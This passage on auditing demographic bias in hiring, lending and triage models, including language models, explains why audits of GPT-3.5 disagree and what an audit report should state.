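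Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.9 points, but An and colleagues found that it favored women. One audit asked for a yes or no and the other for a score, and the résumés and possibly the model versions also differed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) suggests that such choices can matter a great deal. None of its 36 planned demographic comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage remained statistically significant after correction, but asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them had effects about as large as the demographic effects.

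As with tabular data, a swap cannot detect a model that relies on the effects of race or sex on a person's record. Every patient in a set of matched prompts has the same symptoms and history, but a real patient's notes may understate their pain because earlier clinicians took it less seriously. A model that relied on those notes could pass every swap and still violate the 2017 definition. To check for this, an auditor would need a causal model of how race and sex affect patients' records.

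### What an audit report should state

- **Groups:** the sensitive attributes, their categories, and the number of people in every combination, including empty ones.
- **Change:** whether the test swaps only the recorded attribute or also recomputes what it affects. If it recomputes anything, the report should give the graph, the equations and the assumptions that data cannot check.
- **Comparison:** which group each person moves to. If the test pools several groups, the report should give their shares.
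- **Counting rule:** how many people each test flags for race alone, sex alone, either, each separately, and only both together, using the same equations throughout.
- **Outcome:** results for scores as well as decisions, the scale used to measure any interaction, and how many of the people flagged were actually rejected.
- **Settings:** the tolerance, the number of neighbors and the measure of similarity, with results for other reasonable choices.
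- **Uncertainty:** the intervals, the correction for multiple comparisons, and the smallest difference the audit could have detected.
- **Language models:** the exact model and settings, the prompt, the names used for each group, and how often the answer changes when the same prompt is repeated.
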